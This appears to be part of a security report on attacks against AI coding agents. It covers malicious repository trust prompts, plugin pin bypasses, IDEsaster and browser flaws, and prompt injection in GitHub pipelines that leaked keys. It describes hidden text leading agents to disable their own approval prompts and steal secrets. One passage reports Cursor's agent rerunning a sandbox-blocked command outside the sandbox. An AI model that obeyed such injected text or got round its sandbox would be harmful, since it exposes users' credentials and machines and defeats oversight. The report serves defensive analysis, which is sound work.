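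Adversa AI criticizes Anthropic for patching individual settings without reviewing the general practice of accepting settings from a repository. An outside company can't know what Anthropic reviewed internally, but the criticism has some merit. The fixes mostly make settings wait for the user's answer to the trust prompt before taking effect. This helps users who refuse to trust a malicious project but does little for those who accept, and it makes the wording of the prompt much more important.

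### Accepting the trust prompt

Rony Utevsky, a researcher at Adversa AI, studied Claude Code 2.1.129 in detail and then checked three other terminal agents: Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI. In all four, a malicious repository could define an MCP server that started as soon as the user trusted the folder, without any action from the model. The server ran outside any sandbox, with the user's full access to files and the network.

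All four trust prompts also had "yes" preselected, so pressing Enter once accepted them. Adversa AI's comparison shows that the prompts differed in how much information they included about MCP servers.

| | Warns about MCP servers | Lists the project's servers | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.129 | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
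| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Cursor CLI is a separate program from the Cursor editor that Oasis examined. CLI users at least saw a question about MCP servers, whereas editor users could run a malicious task without seeing one.

Gemini CLI's prompt is the most informative. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* notes that its list of server names gives a careful reader something to inspect. However, the attacker chooses those names and can make a malicious server sound like an ordinary development tool. The list is therefore much more useful to someone who knows which servers the project should have than to someone opening the project for the first time.

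Before version 2.1, Claude Code's prompt warned that a project's MCP configuration could execute code, and users could trust the folder while leaving MCP servers off. The newer, less detailed prompt asks "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and no longer offers that choice. The older warning closely resembles the one that Anthropic introduced in August 2025 in response to the hooks report. If they are the same, Anthropic fixed one reported flaw by improving a warning and later removed part of the improvement.

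#### Does trusting a folder mean consenting to its configuration?

Anthropic declined Adversa AI's report as outside its threat model, the set of attacks it designs the product to resist. Anthropic considers the trust prompt the security boundary for everything in a project's configuration, so a user who accepts it has consented to that configuration, including any MCP servers. On this view, CVE-2025-59536 was a vulnerability because code ran before the user answered the prompt, whereas in TrustFall it runs afterwards, as intended.

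There is a reasonable case for this position. It gives users and researchers a clear rule about what should happen before and after a user trusts a project, and Visual Studio Code uses a similar rule. Many people who trust a project are also about to install its dependencies and run its tests, either of which could do as much damage as a malicious MCP server, so blocking the server would often only delay the attack by a few minutes.

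Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic can decide where the boundary lies, but objects that users can't tell from the prompt what they are agreeing to. Users read that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here", but an MCP server can also read SSH keys and other projects elsewhere on the machine. A developer could reasonably think they are only allowing the agent to work in this folder. The objection is strongest for people who want the agent to explain or review unfamiliar code and don't plan to run it.

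Adversa AI also considers Claude Code's warnings inconsistent. A project that asks to skip permission checks triggers the red warning, but one that approves its own MCP servers doesn't. An MCP server can do harm as soon as it starts, whereas skipping permission checks only matters once the model acts. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different parts of the product and that the red warning is an additional layer of protection for one of them. This explanation doesn't give users a reason to expect the difference.

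Adversa AI has the better argument on whether the prompt gives enough information, but it is less clear how many attacks a better prompt would prevent. Adversa AI bases its argument on the prompt's wording and reports no test of how users understand it. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, described earlier, approved a clearly dangerous command, and people who do that may well not study a list of server names.

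Some of Adversa AI's other proposals would depend less on users reading carefully. It wants Claude Code to ignore a project's attempts to approve its own servers, and to ask about each new server separately with "no" preselected, so that a user who pressed Enter without thinking would leave the server off. On teams that share MCP servers, each developer would need to approve them once. This seems a fairly small burden compared with letting a stranger's repository start a program, though the extra questions would add to the interruptions that led vendors to reduce prompts.

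Organizations can already get much of this protection. Claude Code administrators can use centrally managed settings, which a repository cannot override, to stop projects from approving their own servers. Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that his company rarely sees organizations configure these settings securely. An individual developer using the default configuration doesn't have them.

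### Extra approval for hooks in Codex

Adversa AI's comparison did not include Codex, but Datadog Security Labs tested Codex in August 2026 and found that it also started a project's MCP servers as soon as the user trusted the project. This is more surprising than the result for Claude Code because OpenAI had recently added a second approval step for another feature that runs code at startup.

Codex 0.122.0 stopped loading hooks from untrusted projects. Version 0.129.0 began recording each hook's exact definition and skipping the hook until the user had reviewed that definition, except for hooks managed by an administrator. Version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup. If a hook's definition later changes, the user has to approve it again.

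This last feature addresses a weakness of folder-level trust. A user may correctly judge a project to be safe today, but a compromised colleague could add something malicious next month. Codex's record of the approved definition catches changes to the hook itself, but not to the contents of any script the hook refers to.

Datadog found that a malicious repository could get the same result without a hook by using an MCP server, because MCP servers didn't go through the second review. Hooks and MCP servers look different to a developer, but both can start a program before the first prompt, so an attacker can choose whichever has fewer checks.

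Claude Code had no equivalent review for hooks. Hooks had already received much attention, so Datadog looked for another way to run code there too. It found one in environment settings, which are values that programs read when they start or run. A trusted project could set these values for Claude Code, and Datadog used them to make a program from the repository run during one of Claude Code's own Git checks.

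Datadog argues that a blocklist of dangerous environment settings could never be complete, because any program can define what a setting means. Developers who inspect a project by hand face the same problem. They have to find every place where the project can influence what runs, because an attacker needs only one that they miss. Datadog offers a search that finds many of the common places, but cautions that an empty result doesn't show that a project is safe.

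Git has been a frequent source of these flaws. The Claude Code vulnerability that Sonar described also involved a startup check. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) covers GitSpawn, a group of eight flaws across seven agents, four of them unpatched at publication.

Datadog doesn't state which versions of Codex and Claude Code it tested, or whether Codex's sandbox restricted the MCP server. The sandbox is the main protection in Codex's default configuration, so the damage an attacker could do depends heavily on whether it applied. The test shows that code from a trusted project ran before the model acted, but not that the code had full access to the machine.

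Datadog recommends opening unfamiliar repositories in a disposable environment that holds no sensitive credentials. The company sells security monitoring, but this advice doesn't require its products. It also works against attack routes that nobody has discovered yet, because the environment has no sensitive credentials for a malicious program to steal.

### Plugins pinned to a reviewed version

Users can also bring outside code into an agent by installing a plugin, an add-on that gives the agent new abilities and runs with the same access as the agent. A plugin marketplace lists where to download each plugin, but the code usually stays in its author's repository. An author could therefore publish a harmless plugin, wait for people to install it and then replace it with malicious code.

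Marketplaces guard against this by pinning plugins to specific versions. Each saved version of a repository has a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies it. After someone reviews a plugin, the marketplace can record the hash of the reviewed version. The agent should then install only that version, even if the author later changes the plugin.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published in September 2026, reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all failed to enforce plugin version pins. They requested the pinned version but didn't verify that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the agent install different code, and the agent would continue as though it had installed the pinned version. This allowed remote code execution with the user's access rights. Gemini CLI's flaw differed slightly in technical details but had the same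 effect.

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as a single added check, in which the agent compares the version it downloaded with the pin and stops if they don't match. A marketplace can't make this check because the download happens on the user's machine. A marketplace could reduce the risk by limiting where authors can host their plugins, but AIR says this wouldn't protect Gemini CLI and would exclude hosting services that the agents officially support.

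Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' public records on September 27. The table combines both.

| | Fix | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179 | Released in June 2026; Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | AIR verified the fix in August 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No relevant entry in the change log by September 27 |
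| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring it for most users |

Anthropic's release notes for version 2.1.179 don't mention the fix. Digital Matters also found no CVE entry for the flaw and no advisory from any of the four vendors. Developers with automatic updates would have been protected anyway, but those who update by hand and use release notes or the CVE catalogue to identify urgent updates would have had no warning for about three months.

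According to Digital Matters, GitHub's reference page for Copilot CLI describes a pinned plugin as unaffected by later changes to its repository. AIR's finding contradicts this.

#### How serious it was

AIR calls Plugin4Shell a "zero-click" vulnerability because the agent installs the malicious version automatically, with no action by the victim at the time. But the victim must already have installed a plugin, so a new agent installation with no outside plugins isn't exposed. The attacker must also control that plugin's repository, for example by stealing the maintainer's account or taking over a repository that has changed hands. These conditions make the attack considerably harder than putting a malicious project online and waiting for someone to open it.

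Plugin4Shell could affect even developers who had chosen a reputable marketplace and a plugin that someone had reviewed and pinned. There was no prompt for them to refuse, whereas a suspicious developer can refuse to trust the folder in TrustFall. The people most affected by Plugin4Shell were those who relied on pinning to keep them safe.

Some of AIR's claims go further than its evidence. It says the flaw left millions of agents vulnerable, but that figure reflects how widely the products are used, not how many users had a pinned plugin or were attacked. It also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply chain vulnerability in AI agents, meaning one that reaches victims through software they obtain from others, but Donenfeld and Vanunu had described malicious Claude Code project settings as a supply chain risk seven months earlier. AIR sells its own plugin marketplace and says its customers were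 not affected, so it has a reason to emphasize the danger of other marketplaces.

The underlying finding doesn't depend on those claims. Anthropic and OpenAI changed their products in response, and OpenAI's public change log describes the new check. Users of Claude Code and Codex can solve the problem by updating. For Copilot and Gemini CLI, Digital Matters recommends controlling who can add plugin sources and knowing which repositories the pinned plugins come from. These steps make an attack less likely, but users still depend on the honesty and account security of each plugin's maintainer, a dependence that pinning was supposed to remove.

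## Reported flaws: hidden instructions the agent carries out

Prompt injection doesn't always lead to a security flaw. An agent that follows false instructions from a web page can still use only the tools its harness provides, and the harness may block the dangerous ones or ask the user first. In most of the serious reported flaws, the agent uses a tool that needs no approval, such as the one that edits project files, and an ordinary feature of the editor or operating system then turns this action into a data leak or remote code execution.

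Suppose a developer is working on their own project and asks an agent to consult a library's online documentation. Text on the page that human readers can't see leads the agent to change one of the project's configuration files. Many harnesses allow this change without approval because the file is in the project folder. The editor then applies the new configuration and starts the program named in it, so the attacker's program runs with the developer's access.

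The harness checked the edit but not the program, because the editor, not the agent, started the program. A permission mode misses what other software does in response to an edit, unless the harness's designers have identified in advance which files trigger such responses.

The trust prompt doesn't help much either, because it appears when the developer first opens the project. In this example, the developer had written the project and was right to trust it, but the attacker's text came in later from somewhere else.

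### How GitHub Copilot could turn off its own approval prompts

In the Copilot flaw mentioned earlier, an attacker could get Copilot to turn off its own approval requirement. Copilot asked before running terminal commands, but it could edit project files without asking. One of those files held the project's editor settings, including whether terminal commands needed approval. Hidden text could therefore lead Copilot to edit that file and then run the attacker's commands without asking the user. The attack could work with default settings if the user asked Copilot to work on material that contained the hidden text.

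This flaw is CVE-2025-53773. Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773*, an entry in the security company's vulnerability database, attributes it to malicious prompts in source code and to Copilot's ability to modify a project's settings file without approval. It is easy to confuse with CVE-2025-62222, another 2025 flaw that let an attacker run code through Copilot. STAR Labs' *Visual Studio Code CoPilot Chat Extension* (2025) gives CVE-2025-62222 a CVSS score of 8.8. According to Microsoft, an attacker would exploit CVE-2025-62222 through a specially written GitHub issue, and the user would have to enable a particular mode on that issue. CVE-2025-53773 did not require the user to enable a mode on an issue.

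MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) gives CVE-2025-53773 a score of 7.8 and records that an attack requires user interaction, but The Hacker News describes attacks of this kind as requiring none. The two probably define user interaction differently. Someone has to start the agent on the poisoned material, but nobody has to approve anything after that.

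The catalogue entry lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, from version 17.14.0 until the fix in 17.14.12. The settings file that Wiz describes belongs to Visual Studio Code, a separate product despite the similar name. A Visual Studio Code user who checked the entry could easily conclude that the flaw did not affect them. CISA's assessment in the entry, from the day after publication, recorded no exploitation but rated the technical impact as total.

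### IDEsaster

In December 2025, the security researcher Ari Marzouk published the results of six months of testing AI coding tools. Marzouk had found more than 30 flaws, 24 of which already had CVE numbers. The findings are called IDEsaster, after integrated development environments (IDEs), which are code editors with built-in tools for building and testing programs.

Every product Marzouk tested was vulnerable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'*. The products included GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, Zed, Roo Code, Junie, Cline, Gemini CLI and Claude Code.

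Marzouk told The Hacker News that the most surprising result was that the same attack chains worked on all the AI editors. This result is more informative than the number of flaws, because one weakness can receive a separate CVE number in each affected product. The Hacker News describes three such chains.

In one of these flaws, injected text leads the agent to read a sensitive file and then write another file that causes the editor to contact the attacker's server, in a request that can carry the stolen data. Editors routinely contact outside servers, for example to download a description of the format a file should follow. The agent doesn't need a network tool, so a harness that requires approval for every network command wouldn't necessarily catch the leak. This chain received CVE numbers in Cursor, Roo Code and Junie, but not in Copilot or Kiro. Anthropic responded with a security warning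 for Claude Code.

In another chain, the injected text leads the agent to change the project setting that specifies which program the editor uses for a routine job, such as checking code for errors. The next time the editor does that job, it runs the attacker's program. The Hacker News lists Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code, Zed and Claude Code as affected, and Anthropic again responded with a warning.

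For Copilot, this chain is also listed under CVE-2025-53773, so that identifier covers two ways of running an attacker's code. The attacker can have the agent change its own approval rule or change which program the editor runs. Both worked because Copilot could edit the project's settings without asking the user.

The remaining chain also runs the attacker's code, but by having the agent edit a file that defines a multi-folder workspace and can override other settings. Copilot, Cursor and Roo Code each received a CVE number for this flaw.

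#### Which settings the attacks needed

Both chains that run code work only if the harness approves file edits automatically. The Hacker News notes that this was the default for files inside the workspace, so a user could be vulnerable without having loosened any settings. It doesn't mention this condition for the data leak, but the leak also involves writing a file, so a user who had chosen to approve each edit manually would probably have had a chance to stop it.

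The statement about defaults can't be true of all ten products. Claude Code still asked before every file write when Marzouk published the findings, because Anthropic didn't introduce auto mode until March 2026. An attack on Claude Code's default configuration would have needed the user to approve the edit, unlike an attack that proceeds without asking. Many users might well have approved it, because a small change to a configuration file looks like ordinary work.

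The Hacker News gives CVE numbers but no product versions, so users have to look up each CVE to find out whether their version had the flaw.

#### Why old editor features became unsafe

Marzouk told The Hacker News that the makers of these tools don't consider the underlying editor when they plan for attacks. In Marzouk's view, they assume the editor's features are safe because those features have existed for years.

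These features let an editor start whatever program its settings name, which was reasonably safe when only the user, or someone the user trusted, could change those settings. Before agents, an attacker had to supply the whole project to change them, and the trust prompt was designed for that situation. An agent following a stranger's text can change the settings in a project the user wrote, with the user's authority. In the attack chains that run code, the attack could succeed without the user reopening the project.

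Fortune (2025) concludes that the problem is mainly a weakness in how agents work, rather than a flaw in any one tool, because agents connect to an almost unlimited number of data sources. This is a fair description of prompt injection, but vendors can still change the later steps in each chain, which are conventional software. The simplest change is to require approval before the agent edits a file that controls the editor. The protected paths in Claude Code and Codex work roughly this way.

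A list of protected files is reliable only if it is complete. Editors have many settings, and extensions add more, so a vendor may well miss one that can start a program. Datadog made the same objection to blocking dangerous environment settings one by one.

Marzouk also recommends that vendors run the agent's commands in a sandbox and give its tools as few privileges as possible. A sandbox limits the commands, but in these chains the harmful action is carried out by the editor, which normally runs outside the sandbox. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covers research by the security company Pillar on a similar problem, in which software outside an agent's sandbox reads what the agent has produced.

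Marzouk advises users to work only with trusted projects and files, connect only to trusted MCP servers, and check any added sources for hidden instructions. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because hidden instructions can be in a pasted web address, a source file, a project's documentation or even a file name, and some consist of characters that people can't see. A trustworthy MCP server can also pass on text that an attacker wrote elsewhere. A developer who followed the advice strictly would lose much of an agent's usefulness, since reading unfamiliar material is a large part of its work.

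### Browsers built into coding tools

Many coding tools now include a browser so that the agent can read documentation or test the website it is building. The browser also exposes the agent more directly to web pages. The Hacker News describes a flaw in Antigravity, Google's AI code editor, in which a malicious web page could manipulate the model into collecting the user's credentials and code and sending them out through the agent's browser.

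In October 2026, the company Forever Security published flaws in the built-in browsers of Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, Visual Studio Code and Claude Desktop. It named the pattern EMBRACE, for an embedded browser that people trust like a real one. Zorz (2026) explains in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* that an ordinary browser treats every page as potentially hostile. A page can't run commands on the computer, a local file can't read the user's other files, and only the browser controls what the address bar shows. The vendors had relaxed some of these restrictions so that the agent could preview projects and read open pages, and Forever found that each product broke at least one of the three rules.

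The table combines Zorz's account with those of Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, and Spcnet.it's *EMBRACE* (2026).

| | What an attacker could do | What the user had to do | Status on October 29, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Run a program on the user's machine | Visit a web page and press Enter once | Fix released on October 1; version not stated |
| GitHub Copilot | Show a false web address | Believe the address, for example when logging in | Fix released in version 1.1.29 on October 13 |
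| Codex | Read files across the disk | Click a link to a local file | No fix |
| Visual Studio Code | Read files across the disk | Click a link to a local file | No fix |
| Claude Desktop | Read files across the disk | Click a link to a local file | Unclear |

None of these attacks required the user to turn on automatic approval. Each relied on the user doing something that people do many times a day.

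#### Cursor's agent left its own sandbox

Cursor's browser let any web page place content in the box where the user writes to the agent. In Forever's test, the page displayed a harmless-looking button with a command hidden behind it. The agent read the command and asked to run it, and pressing Enter once approved the request.

Cursor's sandbox blocked the command. The agent then ran it again without the sandbox, although the page contained no instruction to do so, and the calculator opened. An attacker could have started any program with the developer's full privileges.

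This seriously weakens the main argument for sandboxes, which is that their limits don't depend on anyone's judgment. That is true only if the agent can't decide to work outside the sandbox. An agent that treats a blocked command as an obstacle to its task will look for a way around it, and here one was available. The agent's behavior would have been just as unsafe if the dangerous command had come from an honest mistake.

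The attack didn't work every time, and its success depended on the language model. Forever reported the flaw on September 10 and received no reply. Cursor fixed it three weeks later without publishing an advisory, as Cornelißen notes, so users can't easily tell whether the fix stopped web pages from reaching the agent, stopped the agent from leaving the sandbox, or did both.

#### A false address in Copilot

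Copilot's browser preview let a web page report its own address and checked only that the address looked plausible. A page showing an attacker's form could report the address of GitHub's login page. Copilot also gave the false address to the agent, so if a user asked whether the page was genuine, the agent might have wrongly said yes.

An attacker would still have needed the user to enter a password or take some other action. Forever confirmed the flaw in version 1.1.27 on September 26. GitHub independently found and fixed it before Forever reported it.

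#### Local files that could read the whole disk

The flaws in Codex, Visual Studio Code and Claude Desktop had the most direct consequences. If a user opened a malicious local file in the built-in browser, the file could read other files on the machine and send them to an attacker. Forever obtained SSH keys, environment files, tokens for publishing packages and private documents from its own test machine.

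The agent's role was to persuade the user to click a link. When a developer asks an agent to set up an unfamiliar project, the agent may follow the project's instructions and offer a link to one of its files. People are probably more willing to click a link from their own assistant than one from a stranger. The model plays no part in the attack after the click, so training it to resist prompt injection would only help stop it from offering the link.

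OpenAI didn't answer Forever's report of July 27, but according to Cornelißen it later told the news site The Register that it knew about the problem and was working on a fix. The release notes for Codex 0.166.0, which came out on the day Forever published, didn't list a fix. Microsoft rejected the report about Visual Studio Code because it considers Workspace Trust the protection against malicious projects. Anthropic first rejected Forever's report about Claude Desktop for the same reason, but accepted an equivalent report that another company, Noma Security, submitted a day after Forever's.

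Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research for Forever, told Zorz that people always trust a project because an AI tool is unusable otherwise, and that the prompt therefore "provides zero protection to the user". This is an exaggeration, since a user who only wants to read a suspicious project can still decline. But Microsoft's position is still weak, because Visual Studio Code and Claude Desktop both have a restriction meant to keep a local page within its project folder, and Forever got around it. The restriction would be pointless if trusting a project meant allowing its pages to read the whole disk.

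As with TrustFall, a fix would do little for developers who later run a malicious project's tests. It would protect developers who trust a project but only intend to look at it. They may reasonably expect that viewing a report in a browser is safe.

Forever sells software that monitors AI agents, so it benefits from publicity about such flaws. Cursor and GitHub have issued fixes, and Anthropic accepted the equivalent report, which suggests that the findings are sound. Until fixes are available, Cornelißen advises against opening unfamiliar local pages in the built-in browser, particularly through links an agent offers, because an ordinary browser restricts such pages much more. Cornelißen also recommends logging in to websites only in an ordinary browser.

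### A repository with no malicious code in it

In the cases above, someone who closely inspected the attacker's project or web page could, in principle, have found the harmful content. In June 2026, researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security team, demonstrated an attack on Claude Code that used a seemingly clean repository. *AI coding agents can be tricked into installing malware* (Ferreira, 2026) describes three levels of indirection, in which every step looked innocuous. Claude Code ran malicious code from outside the repository while trying to fix an error, according to *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection* (Udinmwen, 2026).

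The result was a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. The attacker could then access the developer's API keys and code.

Reports disagree about whether this was prompt injection. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) uses the term, whereas PCWPlus' *A Claude Code-nak csak egy tiszta GitHub kell* presents the attack as something else. Both descriptions are defensible. As in prompt injection, the agent took a harmful step because of material an attacker had prepared. But users want a coding agent to fix errors, and a human developer in a hurry might have taken the same steps.

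A filter that looks for suspicious instructions has little to flag if each step resembles normal troubleshooting. Scanning the repository for malicious code wouldn't help either, because the repository doesn't contain any. A defense would have to examine the code the agent is about to run, or limit what that code can do once it is running.

It is unclear which version of Claude Code and which permission mode the demonstration used, or how Anthropic responded. The demonstration therefore shows that such an attack can work, but not that it works in the default configuration. In June 2026, Claude Code still asked by default before running most commands, so this kind of attack would normally have needed the user's approval or an existing permission that covered the command.

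Under auto mode, now the default, the classifier would have to recognize that a command downloads and runs outside code to block the attack. Even if nothing flagged the command as dangerous, Codex's default sandbox would probably prevent the agent from fetching the malicious code or connecting to the attacker unless the user approved an exception.

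## Reported flaws: agents in automated build pipelines

A build pipeline is a series of jobs that a server runs automatically when a project changes, such as compiling the code, running the tests and publishing a release. GitHub's service for this is GitHub Actions. A project's owner writes a workflow, a file listing the jobs and the events that start them, and GitHub usually runs each job on a temporary virtual machine called a runner. According to Microsoft (2026), a runner may hold a GitHub token, cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages and keys for outside services.

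Pipelines used to run only fixed scripts. Owners now add agents for work that needs some judgment, mainly reviewing pull requests and sorting issues (the bug reports and requests that people post on a project's page). Cyber Security News' *Researchers Hack Google’s Gemini CLI Through Prompt Injections in GitHub Actions* links the use of agents to a surge in pull requests and issues.

An agent on a runner works in headless mode, so nobody can answer a trust prompt or refuse a command. This is why Adversa AI's TrustFall attack has a pipeline variant. The owner or the vendor has to decide what the agent may do before anyone has seen the material it will handle. Much of that material comes from strangers, since anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue on most public projects.

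An attacker can start an agent in a build pipeline by posting an issue, and can post another if the first attempt fails. Attacking a developer's own session requires waiting for the developer to open a project or ask about a web page. Microsoft points out that a public project's workflow files are also public, so the attacker can check beforehand which tools the pipeline's agent has. The agent needs secrets, including a key for the service that runs its model and usually a GitHub token for posting its results. If that token allows code changes, one successful attack may reach everyone who later downloads the software.

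### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack called Comment and Control, which worked on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped extend it beyond Anthropic's product. The name is a play on "command and control", the channel through which criminals direct malware. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), which reproduces Guan's account, explains that GitHub served as the channel. The attacker's instructions arrived in a pull request or an issue, and the stolen credentials came back in a comment or a commit.

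Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's tool for checking pull requests, copied each pull request's title straight into the model's prompt. It also placed no limits on the agent's tools and gave the agent all of the runner's secrets. When Guan put instructions in a title, Claude followed them and published the project's Anthropic key and GitHub token in a comment, presented as a security finding. In Google's Gemini CLI Action, instructions in an issue's title and comments led the agent to post the project's Gemini key publicly.

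GitHub's Copilot agent had better protection. GitHub removed secrets from the environment in which the agent's commands ran, scanned its changes for credentials and put it behind a firewall. The researchers got past all three protections and obtained four credentials. The removal was incomplete, the scanner recognized only familiar formats, and the firewall had to allow traffic to GitHub because Copilot delivers its work there. The attack required a project member to assign the malicious issue to Copilot, but GitHub's normal view of the issue hid the instructions, so even a careful member would have seen an innocent request.

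All three vendors confirmed the findings, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Anthropic gave its flaw a CVSS score of 9.4 and blocked the command Guan had used to list the secrets. Google added warnings to the agent's standing instructions. GitHub called the exposure a known limitation of its design and said it was exploring ways to reduce it.

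Guan objects that the Claude and Gemini agents kept nearly all the tools that made the attack possible. This objection seems right, because blocking one command helps little when others return the same information, and a warning in the prompt can fail in the same way as a label on untrusted text. But Guan did not try a full attack against Anthropic's fix, so it is unclear how much protection the fix adds.

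Anthropic says the review tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". According to Daily AI Bites, Anthropic now tells owners in the documentation to use the tool only on pull requests they trust. This makes it less useful for security review, because the pull requests that most need one come from people the owners don't know.

### Who can start the Claude Code Action

Anthropic's more general Claude Code Action has a safer default, which is meant to let only people with write access to the repository start it. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes how outsiders could start it anyway.

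One flaw was a check that accepted every GitHub App, a kind of automated account, apparently on the assumption that a project administrator had installed it. But an outsider's App can open an issue on any public project. The flaw affected workflows in which the owner had written the agent's prompt, and exploiting it required no unusual setting. An attacker could have taken over Anthropic's repository for the action and changed the code that every project using the action downloads. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, reported the flaw in January 2026, and Anthropic corrected the check four days later.

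The action also has a setting that lets anyone start it. Anthropic's documentation described this as a significant security risk, suitable only for workflows with very limited permissions, such as labelling issues. Yet Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues turned the setting on, and many projects inherited the weakness from it. In February, attackers exploited a similar mistake in the pipeline of Cline, another coding agent.

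RyotaK also disputes that permission to edit issues is "extremely limited". An attacker who stole a token with this permission could edit an issue after a trusted member had posted it but before the agent read it. The agent would treat the attacker's text as the member's request. Anthropic has since made the agent ignore issues and comments edited after the workflow started. It also stopped publishing a summary of each run by default and removed secrets from the environment of the commands that Claude Code starts.

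In April, Microsoft found a gap in the action's removal of secrets. Its researchers ran the action with the setting that lets anyone use it, which also turns on this protection. Claude Code's shell tool ran in a sandbox without the secrets, but its file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox and could still read the project's Anthropic key. The researchers extracted the key despite GitHub's scanner and the model's tendency to withhold credentials. Anthropic blocked access to the relevant system files in Claude Code 2.1.128, six days after Microsoft's report.

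### The Black Hat findings

Elad Meged of Novee Security presented a broader set of attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Each began with a GitHub issue from an account without special privileges. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged attacked the vendors' own repositories so that they could not blame a customer's configuration. According to Meged, the harnesses shared a weakness in which one part labelled something as safe, and another part with more power than the first had allowed for later relied on that label.

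#### Claude Code and CVE-2026-54316

Meged found three flaws in Claude Code's pipeline, the second and third after Anthropic had fixed the previous one. Claude Code ran 23 checks on shell commands, but they treated part of a Git command as harmless text when Git would run it as a program. After Anthropic removed general shell access, Meged reached the secrets through commands that Claude Code approved automatically because they only read data.

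The remaining flaw, CVE-2026-54316, arose because Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages could visit certain sites without approval, including Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026) explains that injected text could direct the agent to an attacker's pages there, even if the owner had restricted its tools, and that the agent's requests could covertly send out files or secrets. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163. The catalogue entry gives it a CVSS score of 6.0 (medium), partly because an attacker first has to get text in front of the agent, which is easy in a pipeline that sorts strangers' issues.

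This flaw also existed outside pipelines because the list of approved sites was built into Claude Code. Auto mode's default rule on network requests also deserves some caution, since a read-only request can still send data out.

#### Gemini CLI and CVE-2026-12537

*GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), OSV's copy of Google's advisory, describes two faults in Gemini CLI. In headless mode, Gemini CLI automatically trusted every project folder and loaded settings from it, so a malicious file in a pull request could run a program on the runner. In the mode that approves every action, it ignored the details of the owner's list of permitted commands, so an owner who thought they had allowed one harmless command had actually allowed every command.

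Meged's attack started from an issue and got around the command restriction. It then reached secrets that Google had removed from the agent's process but left readable in the process that started it.

The description of CVE-2026-12537 in MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) mentions only the malicious settings file, which ran code before the sandbox started. An attacker can put such a file in a pull request but not in an issue, so the CVE entry and the press reports of Meged's talk partly concern different attacks.

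The entry's score is 10.0, the maximum. *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, also lists a score of 7.8 under the older version of the CVSS scale, but Google's advisory gives 10.0 under that version too. The higher score fits a pipeline better because an outsider with no privileges can deliver the file over the network.

Google fixed both faults in Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and version 0.1.22 of its GitHub action. Owners must now declare a folder trusted before a headless run loads settings from it, and Gemini CLI now enforces the command list. The action normally downloads the latest Gemini CLI, but owners who had specified an older version had to change it themselves. CISA recorded no exploitation of this flaw or CVE-2026-54316 on the day each entry appeared.

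#### Codex

In OpenAI's repository, Codex ran twice in the same folder, with more privileges the second time. An attacker's text could make the first run write to AGENTS.md, the project's instruction file for agents, which the second run then loaded as trusted instructions. OpenAI split the work into isolated jobs. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, adds that OpenAI now documents the file as untrusted input, but that other organizations with several agent runs in one workflow may still be vulnerable.

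### Whether the owner had to add a permission

Both Witts and Underhill say that Meged's attacks worked on default configurations, though Claude Code's action doesn't normally accept issues from strangers. Cyber Security News says Codex workflows also have an option that admits everyone if the owner enables it. Meged's issues probably got in because the vendors' staff had opened the workflows to the public, as RyotaK found in Anthropic's case, but the checks that failed afterwards were built into the products.

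| Case | Did the owner have to add a permission? |
|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review, Comment and Control | Yes, for pull requests from outsiders' copies of the project; GitHub withholds secrets from these by default |
| Gemini CLI Action, Comment and Control | Unclear |
| Copilot agent, Comment and Control | None reported, but a member had to assign the issue |
| Claude Code Action, faulty check on Apps | No |
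| Claude Code Action, example workflow for issues | No, if the owner copied the example; it already admitted anyone |
| Claude Code Action, file-reading tool | Yes; Microsoft tested with anyone admitted |
| Claude Code, Black Hat | Probably, to admit strangers |
| Gemini CLI, CVE-2026-12537 | No; headless mode trusted the folder automatically |
| Gemini CLI, ignored command list | No; Google recommended such a list for sorting strangers' issues |
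| Codex, Black Hat | Probably, to admit strangers; the workflow also had to share a folder between runs |

The example workflow and the ignored command list are the most troubling cases, because owners became vulnerable by following the vendor's guidance. Anthropic had warned about the setting that admits anyone, but if its own engineers used it in their repository and published it in an example, ordinary project owners could hardly be expected to avoid it.

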